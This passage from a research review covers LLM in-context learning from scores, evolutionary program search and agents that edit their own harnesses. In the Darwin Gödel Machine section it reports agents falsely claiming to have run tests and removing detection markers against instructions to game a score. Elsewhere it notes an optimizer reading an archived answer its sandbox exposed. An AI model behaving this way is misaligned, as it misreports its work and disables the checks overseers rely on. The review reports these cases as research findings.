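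With the previous version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showing the true outcomes instead of hiding them raised the average only from 20.1 to 21.8 hits, a difference that could be due to chance. Wainrib and colleagues conclude that models begin to learn from feedback once they are capable enough. But they ran the shuffled condition only on Sonnet 4.6, so the two versions can be compared only on shown versus hidden outcomes. The prompts that hid the outcomes also had somewhat different instructions from the prompts with feedback.

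### Smaller effects in later tests

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested six families of language models in September 2026. The models chose genes in 20 CRISPR screens, which are experiments that alter thousands of genes to see which affect an outcome such as drug resistance. Each model chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. In some runs, the researchers hid the outcomes rather than shuffling them, but kept the list of already tested genes in the prompt. They reported these runs for one model from every family except OpenAI's GPT. Each score is the number of hits a model found divided by the number expected from random choice.

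| Model | Outcomes hidden | Outcomes shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 | 0.33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.55 | 3.86 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.32 | 2.65 | 0.33 |

All five models in the table did better when they were shown the outcomes, but only by 8% to 14%. The equivalent gain for Sonnet 4.6 in the earlier test was 44%. Most of these five models' performance came from what they knew before seeing the first result.

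Edwards and colleagues also built AssayFormer, a small network that they trained on 1,349 past screens to choose genes based on the outcomes so far. Its first choices were worse than the language models', but it gained substantially more from feedback and finished with a score of 4.83. Combining the two gave the best results. When Gemini chose the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer chose them for the other seven, the score was 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone.

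Other studies found little or no benefit from feedback. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (November 2026), Zeng and Luo had Anthropic's Opus 5 improve a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. The program started with 96 measurements and received 96 more in each of six rounds. In one condition, the model revised the program after every round. In another, it made a single recommendation in the first round, and after that the software only retrained the program.

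Across 36 sets of protein data, the two conditions gave almost the same results. Repeated feedback changed the main measure of accuracy by −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.028 to +0.007), which leaves room for a small benefit or a small loss. Some of the model's edits were still useful. When the software chose the measurements at random, the edited versions of the program ranked mutations more accurately than the unedited one. Zeng and Luo did not test whether a single recommendation would have worked as well in that case.

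*FGSS-BO* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, October 2026) shuffled outcomes in a search for better ways to grow retinal cells. The control was only partial, because the part of the system that predicted scores kept the true history. True feedback led to a better final result (0.813 against 0.786), but shuffled feedback led to better results on average along the way (0.675 against 0.640). With six pairs of runs, both differences could be due to chance. The system used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

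### Reacting to scores without gaining from them

A model can respond to its scores without making better choices. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, tested for a response by measuring the model's next proposal instead of the final result. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose 12 settings for adapting a neural network that predicts how waves and fluids move. The researchers went back to three points in each of 18 completed runs, shuffled the scores and asked the model to choose again.

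As a check, the researchers also rewrote the scores in another notation, such as 1.29e-2 for 0.0129, without changing their values. In all 18 runs, shuffling the scores changed the next proposal more than the new notation did. The typical difference was equivalent to switching one of the 12 settings to another option. One setting, the number of steps ahead that the network practises predicting, changed in 49.6% of proposals after a shuffle. It changed in only 14.4% when the researchers repeated the original prompt, which shows how much the model's choices vary by chance.

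The scores therefore affected what the model did next. But Chan and Mora Jimenez did not continue the runs after shuffling, so their test does not show that the model responded sensibly. The model also had little room to improve, since before it saw any score, its typical first proposal was already better than about 92% of randomly chosen settings.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models react too strongly to new results. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven problems such as choosing the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Another model read each tested model's reasoning and estimated how confident that model was that a given ingredient belonged in the best combination.

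Their test uses a property of rational beliefs. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident should already be more confident today. If bₜ is the strength of a belief after round t, then on average

```
E[ bₜ₊₁ | bₜ ] = bₜ
```

so nobody should be able to predict from bₜ whether the belief will rise or fall. In the experiments, strong beliefs tended to weaken in the next round and weak ones tended to strengthen. Errors in measuring the beliefs would produce the same pattern, but it remained after the researchers corrected for them. All five models overreacted. This counts against a literal version of the idea that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference.

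The models' proposals, however, stayed close to combinations they had already tried, which Akke and colleagues call "context-stickiness". References to exploring appeared in 92% of the models' reasoning records, but most models explored less than the classical methods. To test the cause, the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt and let the model consult a statistical tool that still had them. The model then explored more, but its overall results improved on some problems and got worse on others.

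### What could explain the different results

The most obvious difference between the early tests is how capable the models were. Gupta and colleagues mainly used small open models and a 2024 version of Claude, and Wainrib and colleagues saw a clear effect only with Sonnet 4.6. But capability does not fully explain the results. Edwards and colleagues tested five models both with and without feedback. Without it, the strongest model found nearly twice as many hits as the weakest, but all five gained about the same amount from feedback.

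Invalid proposals may have hidden some learning. With feedback, 45.3% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed were real but not on the list of available genes, so the software replaced them with random choices. This share rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth, when the model had more results to learn from. For Sonnet 4.6, the overall share was 9.1%. Without feedback, the share also fell, from 33.3% for Sonnet 4.5 to 2.6% for Sonnet 4.6, but the number of hits hardly changed. Following the list therefore helped little unless the model also had a good idea of which genes to pick.

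The number of results the model sees also matters. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the model had four chances to respond to outcomes and tried less than 4% of the genes. Sonnet 4.6 had nine chances and tried 12.5%, and its lead over the version without feedback grew from round to round. A test that stopped after five rounds would have shown a smaller effect.

Strong prior knowledge can make feedback less useful, because a model that can name most of the likely hits in advance has less to learn. But a model may also need prior knowledge to use feedback. Sonnet 4.6 could turn one hit into several only because it already knew which genes work together. In such cases, the scores mostly help a model choose among ideas it already has.

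This strategy works when successes come in recognizable groups. The feedback effect for Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 3.5 hits on one measurement to 30.6 on another, and Wainrib and colleagues attribute the largest gains to hits belonging to the same gene families. Their outcomes were also clean because the software looked them up in a fixed table. Repeated laboratory measurements would be noisier, which might reduce the effect.

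Akke and colleagues suggest another reason why shuffling the outcomes had no effect in Gupta and colleagues' test. The shuffled prompt still contains the same genes, so a model that stays close to the genes it has already tried may search the same area whether the outcomes are true or false, even if it is sensitive to them. Akke and colleagues did not test this by shuffling. If they are right, the model responded more to which genes were listed than to which had succeeded, so it still would not have learned what it could from the scores.

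The list of earlier attempts may also explain why false rewards worked almost as well as true ones in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. A model can use the list to avoid repeating earlier attempts, which can improve the results even without scores.

### How a frozen network could learn in context

It may seem odd that a network with fixed weights could learn from scores at all. A short calculation shows how it can. Suppose each attempt is a list of numbers xᵢ with a score yᵢ, and a simple program predicts the score of a new attempt x as w·x, which multiplies each number in x by a weight in w and adds up the results. If training starts with all the weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the past attempts, the prediction becomes

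```
α · [ y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + ... + yₙ(xₙ·x) ]
```

where α sets the size of the step. This is a weighted sum of the past scores, and the weight xᵢ·x is a rough measure of how similar attempt i is to the new one.

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks whose attention layers compute weighted sums over the text in the context window. A simplified attention layer with suitable fixed weights can produce exactly the prediction above, and further layers can imitate further training steps. In work published from 2022 onwards, researchers trained small transformers on many problems of this kind and found that training produced similar solutions. Shuffling the scores would change such a network's predictions because it would pair scores with the wrong attempts.

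Algorithm distillation, a method from 2022, produces a similar ability for choosing actions. Researchers record a reinforcement-learning algorithm as it improves at a task over many episodes, then train a transformer to predict each action from everything that came before, including the early failures. To predict well, the transformer has to learn how the algorithm improves. It can then improve in the same way on new, similar tasks without any change to its weights.

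These experiments show that a frozen transformer can learn from scores, but they used small networks trained for that purpose. Developers train large language models mainly to predict text and then to give better answers. Gupta and colleagues point out that transformers can do Bayesian inference in context after suitable training, but that the usual training of language models does not obviously produce this skill. Even when feedback improves a model's results, the improvement does not show how the model used the feedback. Sonnet 4.6 may have connected a hit to a gene family it had read about, without doing anything like gradient descent.

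AssayFormer shows how much training can matter. In the last stage, Edwards and colleagues rewarded it only for hits beyond those that a version without access to the outcomes would have found. The default network has about 4.4 million weights, a tiny fraction of a large language model's, yet it gained more from feedback than any of the language models they tested both with and without outcomes.

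## How much of the gain comes from the search method itself?

A record set by AlphaEvolve or ShinkaEvolve may come partly from the language model, the number of attempts, the rules for building on earlier programs, the hints in the prompt and the way people set up the problem. Even when a model learns from its scores, the islands and selection formulas that engineers build around it may be unnecessary. Researchers can test this by changing one factor and holding the others fixed.

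### Two simple baselines

Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal made this comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Their first baseline is best-of-N sampling. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, the software adds three programs from the previous generation, with their scores, to the prompt. It picks them at random from the programs that ran without errors, so a poor program is as likely to be chosen as a good one. After ten generations, it starts over.

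The researchers compared two baselines, best-of-N and sequential sampling, with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the Gemini 2.5 family. Best-of-N beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two.

The table shows five of the problems. Higher scores are better except for the uncertainty inequality. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle with three of them as corners is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's results are included for reference because its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

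| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Best-of-N | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn problem | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

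ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because each full comparison cost more than $70, so one lucky or unlucky run could change the count. However, the researchers had tuned its settings because it was not competitive with the defaults. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

The pattern held in two other areas. On ten optimization contests with 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, but best-of-N beat it on only two. First drafts almost never ran in the competitions, so even these simple baselines needed feedback, through an extra step in which the model read error messages and repaired its program.

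### Hints and the framing of the problem

ShinkaEvolve reached its record total for packing circles in all three runs that used the expert hints in its default prompt, and in one of three runs with a plain prompt. Six runs are only weak evidence that the hints help. If the hints made no difference, four successes among six runs would include all three hinted runs 20% of the time.

The same hints made the baselines slightly worse. Best-of-N fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Best-of-N did reach ShinkaEvolve's total with 1,000 samples when given a ready-made function that calculates the best radii exactly. A fair comparison therefore requires giving every method the same prompt, but that prompt may still suit one method better than another.

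The framing of the problem had a larger effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns the distance from zero beyond which a function is never negative. The function's Fourier transform, which describes it as a mixture of waves, has its own such distance. For functions that meet certain conditions, the product of the two distances can't fall below some constant C. Nobody knows C, but each suitable function gives an upper limit on it, and the goal is to find the lowest limit.

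AlphaEvolve's version of the problem built f from four standard polynomials, and the search set how much of each to use. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines lowered the known limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit by a further 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 from searching within the old one.

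Narrowing a problem had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited each circle's radius to 0.1, all three methods ended at the same lower total. The search systems worked within these framings, which experts had chosen.

### Equal numbers of tokens

An evolutionary system's prompt contains earlier programs as well as the task, so each attempt uses more tokens than an independent sample. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. With GPT-5 mini, an evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of attempts therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

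When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. It won by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where many small edits to a good program kept improving it.

Changing the unit of comparison alone lowered evolution's average lead from 9% to 7%. Checking the programs made a larger difference. One system seemed to do five times as well as sampling at scheduling database transactions, but its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without such programs, its lead was 2%.

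The size of evolution's lead over sampling also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by an average of 30% on three of the tasks, including two on which it had barely won with GPT-5 mini. The evolutionary runs with GPT-5 mini were still improving when the comparison ended, so larger budgets might favour them. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, a 2026 paper on programs that manage mobile networks, gives clearer evidence for evolution. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 64 proposals per run, and evolution kept improving while independent prompting gained little after the first few proposals. The budget was set in proposals, though, so evolution may have used more tokens.

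### Which parts of the search matter

A much simpler method than evolution is to keep the best program so far and ask the model for many edits to it. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) started from this method and added the parts of two larger systems one at a time. It compared 30 designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No design was reliably the best. Occasionally building on an older program helped on some problems and hurt on others. Versions close to the full OpenEvolve system generally did worse than simpler ones.

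*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) used nearly the same simple search, with up to 512 edits per round. In 14 rounds, which took under five hours on eight processors, a model with 20 billion weights packed the 26 circles with a total radius of 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's. With equal numbers of model outputs, the method beat repeated edits to the original program on circle packing and on a problem about overlapping functions, but made no significant difference on the sets problem.

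These results support building on a good program but give less reason to add populations and diversity rules. Beck and colleagues also found that removing the initial code and advice did not hurt results on circle packing but made them substantially worse on the overlap problem.

### Picking the luckiest candidate

An evaluator can only estimate how often an agent answers correctly, whereas it can measure a circle packing exactly. Gideoni and colleagues studied this problem by having search systems design harnesses for an agent that answers questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Testing one design typically costs $1 to $10, so the searches used only 90 answers per design, three for each of 30 questions.

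The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a search produces 50 designs, and every one has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly. The standard deviation of a score based on 90 answers is

```
√(0.4 × 0.6 / 90) ≈ 0.052
```

or 5.2 percentage points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner will appear to be right about 52% of the time. On new questions, its accuracy will fall back to about 40%.

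Now suppose one of the 50 designs is really better, with a 45% chance of a correct answer. It will get the highest score only about one time in eight. If the evaluator then tests the top ten designs on 900 new answers each, the chance of choosing the better one rises to about one in two. The two rounds take 13,500 answers in total, whereas testing all 50 designs on 900 answers each would take 45,000.

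The real searches showed the same pattern. The accuracy of the selected designs fell by more than 10% when the researchers tested them on a later year's competition instead of the questions used in the search. The later questions were probably harder, but a simple hand-written design, majority vote, lost only about 5% and beat all the automatically selected designs. Majority vote asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. When the researchers added a second round of testing for the top 20% of designs, best-of-N sampling found one about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

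Luck can also decide which search method looks best, even if the evaluator is exact. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve did best in the average single run, but EvoX came first when the researchers kept the best of all 40. The better choice may therefore depend on how many runs someone can do. EvoX also rose from last to first on a task about sending data between cloud data centres at low cost. But when Oved and colleagues later checked the programs, they found that EvoX's best program for that task reported its costs incorrectly. Without that program, EvoX's lead disappeared.

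### What the model contributes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the search procedure fixed and changed the model in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* They tested 15 models on eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, finding equations and packing items into bins. On each task, every model started from the same candidates and ran for 30 generations of ten proposals. They measured each model's initial ability separately, as the best of 12 answers without search.

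Models with higher initial ability generally finished with better results, but models with almost the same initial ability could finish with very different results. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving its route through 60 cities, while Mistral 7B kept proposing very different routes with little improvement. How often a model improved on the best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as initial ability did.

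That link is partly built in, because a run can only reach a high score by improving on its earlier best. A more informative measure is how often a proposal beats the earlier candidates the language model was shown. Adding this measure to a statistical model that already included initial ability and edit size raised the share of variation explained from 20% to 37%.

Novelty alone did not predict success. New kinds of candidates led to more breakthroughs only when the search stayed close to good solutions. This may not hold for every problem, since Redko and colleagues found that greedy searches did badly when the best solutions were isolated.

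The researchers also replaced some of a model's proposals with proposals from another model that had similar initial ability but improved on earlier candidates less often. Results worsened steadily on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. This supports the idea that small, reliable improvements cause success, although the two models may also differ in other ways. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old by late 2026, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models.

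### Comparisons with searches that use no language model

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado et al., October 2026) compared four language models with classical methods at designing spacecraft controllers. Each candidate was a list of numbers that set both the controller and a certificate, a mathematical function that proves something about the controller's behaviour. Software checked every certificate. The docking task, for example, was to minimize the number of steps within which the controller is guaranteed to bring the spacecraft to its target.

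Each method had the same number of proposals and was run 20 times on each task. The language models wrote only about one in eight proposals on docking and pursuit and one in five on attitude control (turning the spacecraft to the right orientation). The rest were random changes to earlier designs. The table gives the median results.

| Method | Docking steps (lower is better) | Pursuit radius (lower is better) | Attitude range in degrees (higher is better) |
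|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.02857 | 105.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.02960 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.02986 | 102.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.04009 | 99.9 |
| Best standard classical method | 52 | 0.03388 | 105.2 |
| Classical certificate optimizer | 40 | 0.02862 | not tested |

Random changes alone gave a median of 152 steps on docking, so a small share of proposals from Astra or Sol made a large difference. Both models also beat the best standard method in every run of docking and pursuit. But the standard methods chose certificates by textbook rules, while the models chose the controller and certificate together. When the researchers built a classical optimizer that also fitted the certificate to the goal, most of the models' lead disappeared. Astra still came out ahead in every pursuit run, by about 0.2%.

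Jain and colleagues removed intermediate feedback from some runs by showing the model only the starting designs throughout, while keeping the number of proposals the same. Astra's median on docking was 38 steps with or without feedback. Its first batch of proposals was already close to its final result, so prior knowledge and repeated sampling seem to have been enough. Sol did better on pursuit with feedback (0.02960) than without it (0.03259; p = 0.048), although the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers detected no difference for gpt-oss on either task.

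None of the four models detectably beat CMA-ES, a classical evolutionary algorithm, on attitude control. But when the models wrote every proposal, Opus rose to 115.7 degrees and beat CMA-ES in 19 of 20 runs. Sol fell to 93.7 degrees because it kept submitting near-copies. A hand-tuned controller reached 126.9 degrees, better than any search's median.

A smaller experiment on docking compared the effects of changing the optimizer and changing the model. It used a simulated cost, where lower is better, and two starting designs. With Sol as the model, four optimizers, including GEPA, ended with costs between 0.81 and 1.99. One of the four, prime-agent, has the model write and run its own search code. It did best from the first starting design and worst from the second. When prime-agent was run with three newer models, all ended between 0.73 and 0.76. The newer models also used more reasoning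 effort than Sol, so the improvement may not come from the models alone. Two searches without a language model ended between 1.88 and 3.02.

### The case for more elaborate systems

Engineers who build complex systems can reply that a $20 budget is too small to show what those systems can do. On the kissing problem, ShinkaEvolve and the baselines found at most 438 spheres, far below the 592 that mathematicians already knew and the 593 that AlphaEvolve found. A tie between methods that all failed is little evidence about which would succeed with more time. Gideoni and colleagues think their results hold for larger budgets, and cite a later study in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

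Harder problems may also need more steps than one program can take. Georgiev and colleagues stress that when AlphaEvolve searches for a mathematical object, a new program can continue from what earlier programs found. Independent samples each have to start from scratch.

Some additions do help a system outperform other complex systems. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the model write up to seven different programs per response, with more when progress stalled. At equal cost, their system beat three others on 15 of 16 combinations of task and model, although the three did not include plain best-of-N sampling. In one control, the model wrote each program in a separate call with the same prompt. With about 800 programs in each run, writing several per response gave results about 5% better than this control on the uncertainty inequality. Neither version showed the model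 scores within a batch, so the benefit came from writing the programs together rather than from extra feedback.

*Relay, Don't Route* (2026) describes another addition, in which one model hands its population of programs to another during the run. This gave the highest average score in 11 of 12 combinations of task and budget.

An agent can also choose how to search, as prime-agent does. With Sol, each prime-agent run took about ten minutes and cost at most $1.49, while the other three optimizers took two to five hours and cost $12 to $46. One optimizer in these experiments read an archived answer when its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, allowed it to, so a good result may not come from searching at all.

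Ordinary software can also choose the search design. Gupta, Lei and colleagues found that early progress predicted final results. They started several designs at once, stopped the weak ones and gave the remaining budget to the others. This worked better than committing to one design picked at random or running several without stopping any.

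## Can an agent improve itself this way without training?

In most of the experiments so far, the optimizer model worked on something separate from itself, such as an instruction for another model or a way to pack circles. But an agent is a frozen model plus a harness made of text and code, so a model that can edit programs can edit the harness it runs in. If the edited version then makes the next edit, an agent that gets better at programming might also get better at improving itself.

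### What an agent can change

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) distinguishes the answer to a single task from the parts of a system that persist: the model, the harness, the environment, and the improver, which is the procedure that proposes changes. Changing the model's weights means training it. An agent with a frozen model can still change the following:

- its instructions, for example by adding a rule to run all tests before finishing
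- its memory, such as notes on which approaches failed
- its tools, for example by replacing an editor that rewrites whole files with one that changes a single line
- its control code, which sets how many attempts to make and when to stop
- the improver itself

Inference-time self-improvement comes in three degrees. In one-off tuning, a loop improves the agent on a fixed set of tasks and then stops, which is how GEPA normally works. In accumulation, the agent keeps saving lessons as new tasks arrive, but the way it learns them doesn't change. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a strict form of accumulation, in which the agent meets each task only once and may have no chance to retry. In recursion, the method of improvement also improves.

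Let Aₖ be the agent after k rounds, Iₖ the improver, and Dₖ the scores and records that the improver reads. Then:

```
Aₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Aₖ, Dₖ)     the improver changes the agent
Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ             one-off tuning and accumulation
Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Iₖ, Dₖ)     recursion
```

In some systems a single program is both agent and improver, so one edit changes both.

An agent's rising score does not show that its improver got better. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks at first, 35% after one round and 45% after two. The second gain is smaller, but the remaining tasks are probably harder, so the improver could be better, worse or the same. A fair test gives the old and new improvers the same starting agent and the same budget. If the new one takes the original agent from 20% to 40% in one round, it is better than the old one, which reached 35%.

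### From proofs to experiments

The idea is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Real agents can't produce such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool, which may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Later systems therefore make a change and measure the result.

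The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system of this kind. It started with a short program that took a piece of code and a scoring function, asked a language model for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave this program its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to other problems. With GPT-4, the average result rose over successive rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell.

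Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), from 2024, searches for whole agents. A "meta-agent" writes new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write more. The meta-agent never changes, so this is one-off tuning. By contrast, Gödel Agent can replace parts of its own program while it is running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

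Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own code. The starting agent had a frozen model and only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. An archive holds every working version found so far, and each iteration has five steps:

1. Ordinary software picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
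2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The evaluator tests the new agent on a few coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the software adds it to the archive.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real Python projects. Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

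The starting agent was deliberately simple, so part of the gain came from adding fairly ordinary features. For example, the final agent could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. It scored about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced.

Selection also inflated some of the scores. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark.

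Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with two reduced versions. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so the editor stayed the same even if other agents improved. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The second kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system scored higher than either version on both benchmarks.

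The first comparison is evidence that recursion helps, because the two versions differed in whether improved agents did the editing. The second shows that self-editing is not enough without a way to recover from mistakes. On SWE-bench, two agents in the best agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents before the lineage produced an agent better than all its predecessors.

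The recursion is incomplete, however, because the DGM cannot change its archive or the rule for choosing parents. It also depends on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks is better at editing itself. That is plausible for programming, but an agent that got better at answering customers' questions would not necessarily become a better programmer.

### The removed markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to try to reduce false reports. The agents sometimes wrote that they had run a tool, such as a set of tests, when they had not, and later relied on the invented results. The researchers marked the records of real tool use so that a checking function could recognize invented records. They then ran the DGM with a score that rewarded fewer false reports.

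Some of the resulting edits dealt with the problem as intended. But in one case, the DGM removed the markers against its instructions. The checking function could then no longer detect false reports, so the score improved even though the fault remained.

The edit was possible because the markers, unlike AlphaEvolve's evaluation code, were in code the agent could change. But the DGM's archive preserved the change, so people could trace it.

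### Meta-Harness and the value of full records

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to improve the harness around another model. The agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Ordinary software saves the code, scores and complete records of every earlier harness in a folder. In each round, Claude Code searches the folder, decides which versions to build on and writes new harnesses, which the evaluator then tests. A typical run covers about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

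A single test can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than the context window holds, so Claude Code reads selectively. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

In one run, the first two harnesses each combined a structural change with new prompt wording, and both did worse than before. Claude Code wrote that the wording might be the common cause and tested the structural changes separately. It later tried a safer addition, which produced the best harness of the run.

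In one text classification test, a model saw labelled examples one at a time and then labelled new cases. The researchers varied what the editor could read. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on the tasks used for the search.

| Available to the editor | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
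| Code, scores and full records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

With the same number of harness evaluations for each method, best-of-N sampling found a harness that scored 44.2. The best harness from GEPA scored 40.2, the best from OpenEvolve 43.3, and the best from TTT-Discover, another search method, 45.6. Feedback therefore beat independent sampling by a wide margin only when the editor could read full records of what had happened. Reading those records uses many more tokens, though, so the lead might be smaller if the methods had equal token budgets.

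On separate test questions, the selected harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for Agentic Context Engineering, the playbook method. Most of the difference came from one of the three datasets, on predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29.0% to 45.0%. On a chemistry dataset, accuracy fell from 16.0% to 14.0%.

Lee and colleagues also tried TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. With Opus 4.6 as the model, the new harness solved 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two human-designed harnesses from which the search started, a difference of one or two tasks. The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, though the researchers checked the code for answers to specific tasks.

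Meta-Harness is one-off tuning, because Claude Code never changed. *Self-Harness* (2026) comes closer to self-improvement, since the same frozen model does the tasks and edits the harness. The model proposes limited edits to marked parts of the harness, and software accepts an edit only if performance does not drop on either of two sets of tasks, one of which is hidden from the model. Success rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. One edit fixed a harness that let the agent finish without writing the required answer file. Because the acceptance rule uses both sets of tasks, neither is a fully independent test of the final harness.

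### Escher-Loop, where optimizers compete

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Escher-Loop*, gave the improver a score of its own. Their system has two populations. The task agents are programs that try to solve a problem, such as circle packing. The optimizers are programs that write the prompts with which a language model improves the task agents. Each round has four steps:

1. Ordinary software picks several optimizers and gives them the same task agents.
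2. Each optimizer produces a new task agent, and the evaluator scores it.
3. The software compares the new task agents in pairs and counts a win for the optimizer behind the better one.
4. One optimizer rewrites a sample of the optimizers into a new one, which joins the population.

The system uses wins because raw gains would be misleading. An optimizer that worked on the first, poor task agents could improve them easily, while a later one has to improve agents that are already good. The wins feed into Elo ratings, a method from chess. In its standard form, a player with rating R₁ who meets one with rating R₂ has the expected result E, and the rating then changes according to the actual result S:

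```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))
new R₁ = R₁ + K(S − E)
```

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much ratings change after each result. With K = 32, an optimizer rated 1200 gains 16 points for beating an opponent with the same rating and about 24 for beating one rated 1400.

The optimizers changed in sensible ways. When progress stalled, for example, one evolved version switched from showing the language model the best earlier programs to showing it six varied ones.

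The table compares the full system with reduced versions on two problems. Each run had a budget equivalent to 10 million tokens. Higher scores are better, and each figure is an average over repeated runs, three for each reduced version.

| Version | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve's human-designed optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Fixed pool of 50 hand-picked optimizers | 0.568 | 0.988 |
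| Evolving optimizers with random ratings | 0.739 | 0.964 |
| Evolving optimizers with equal ratings | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Best evolved optimizer, kept fixed | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Full Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

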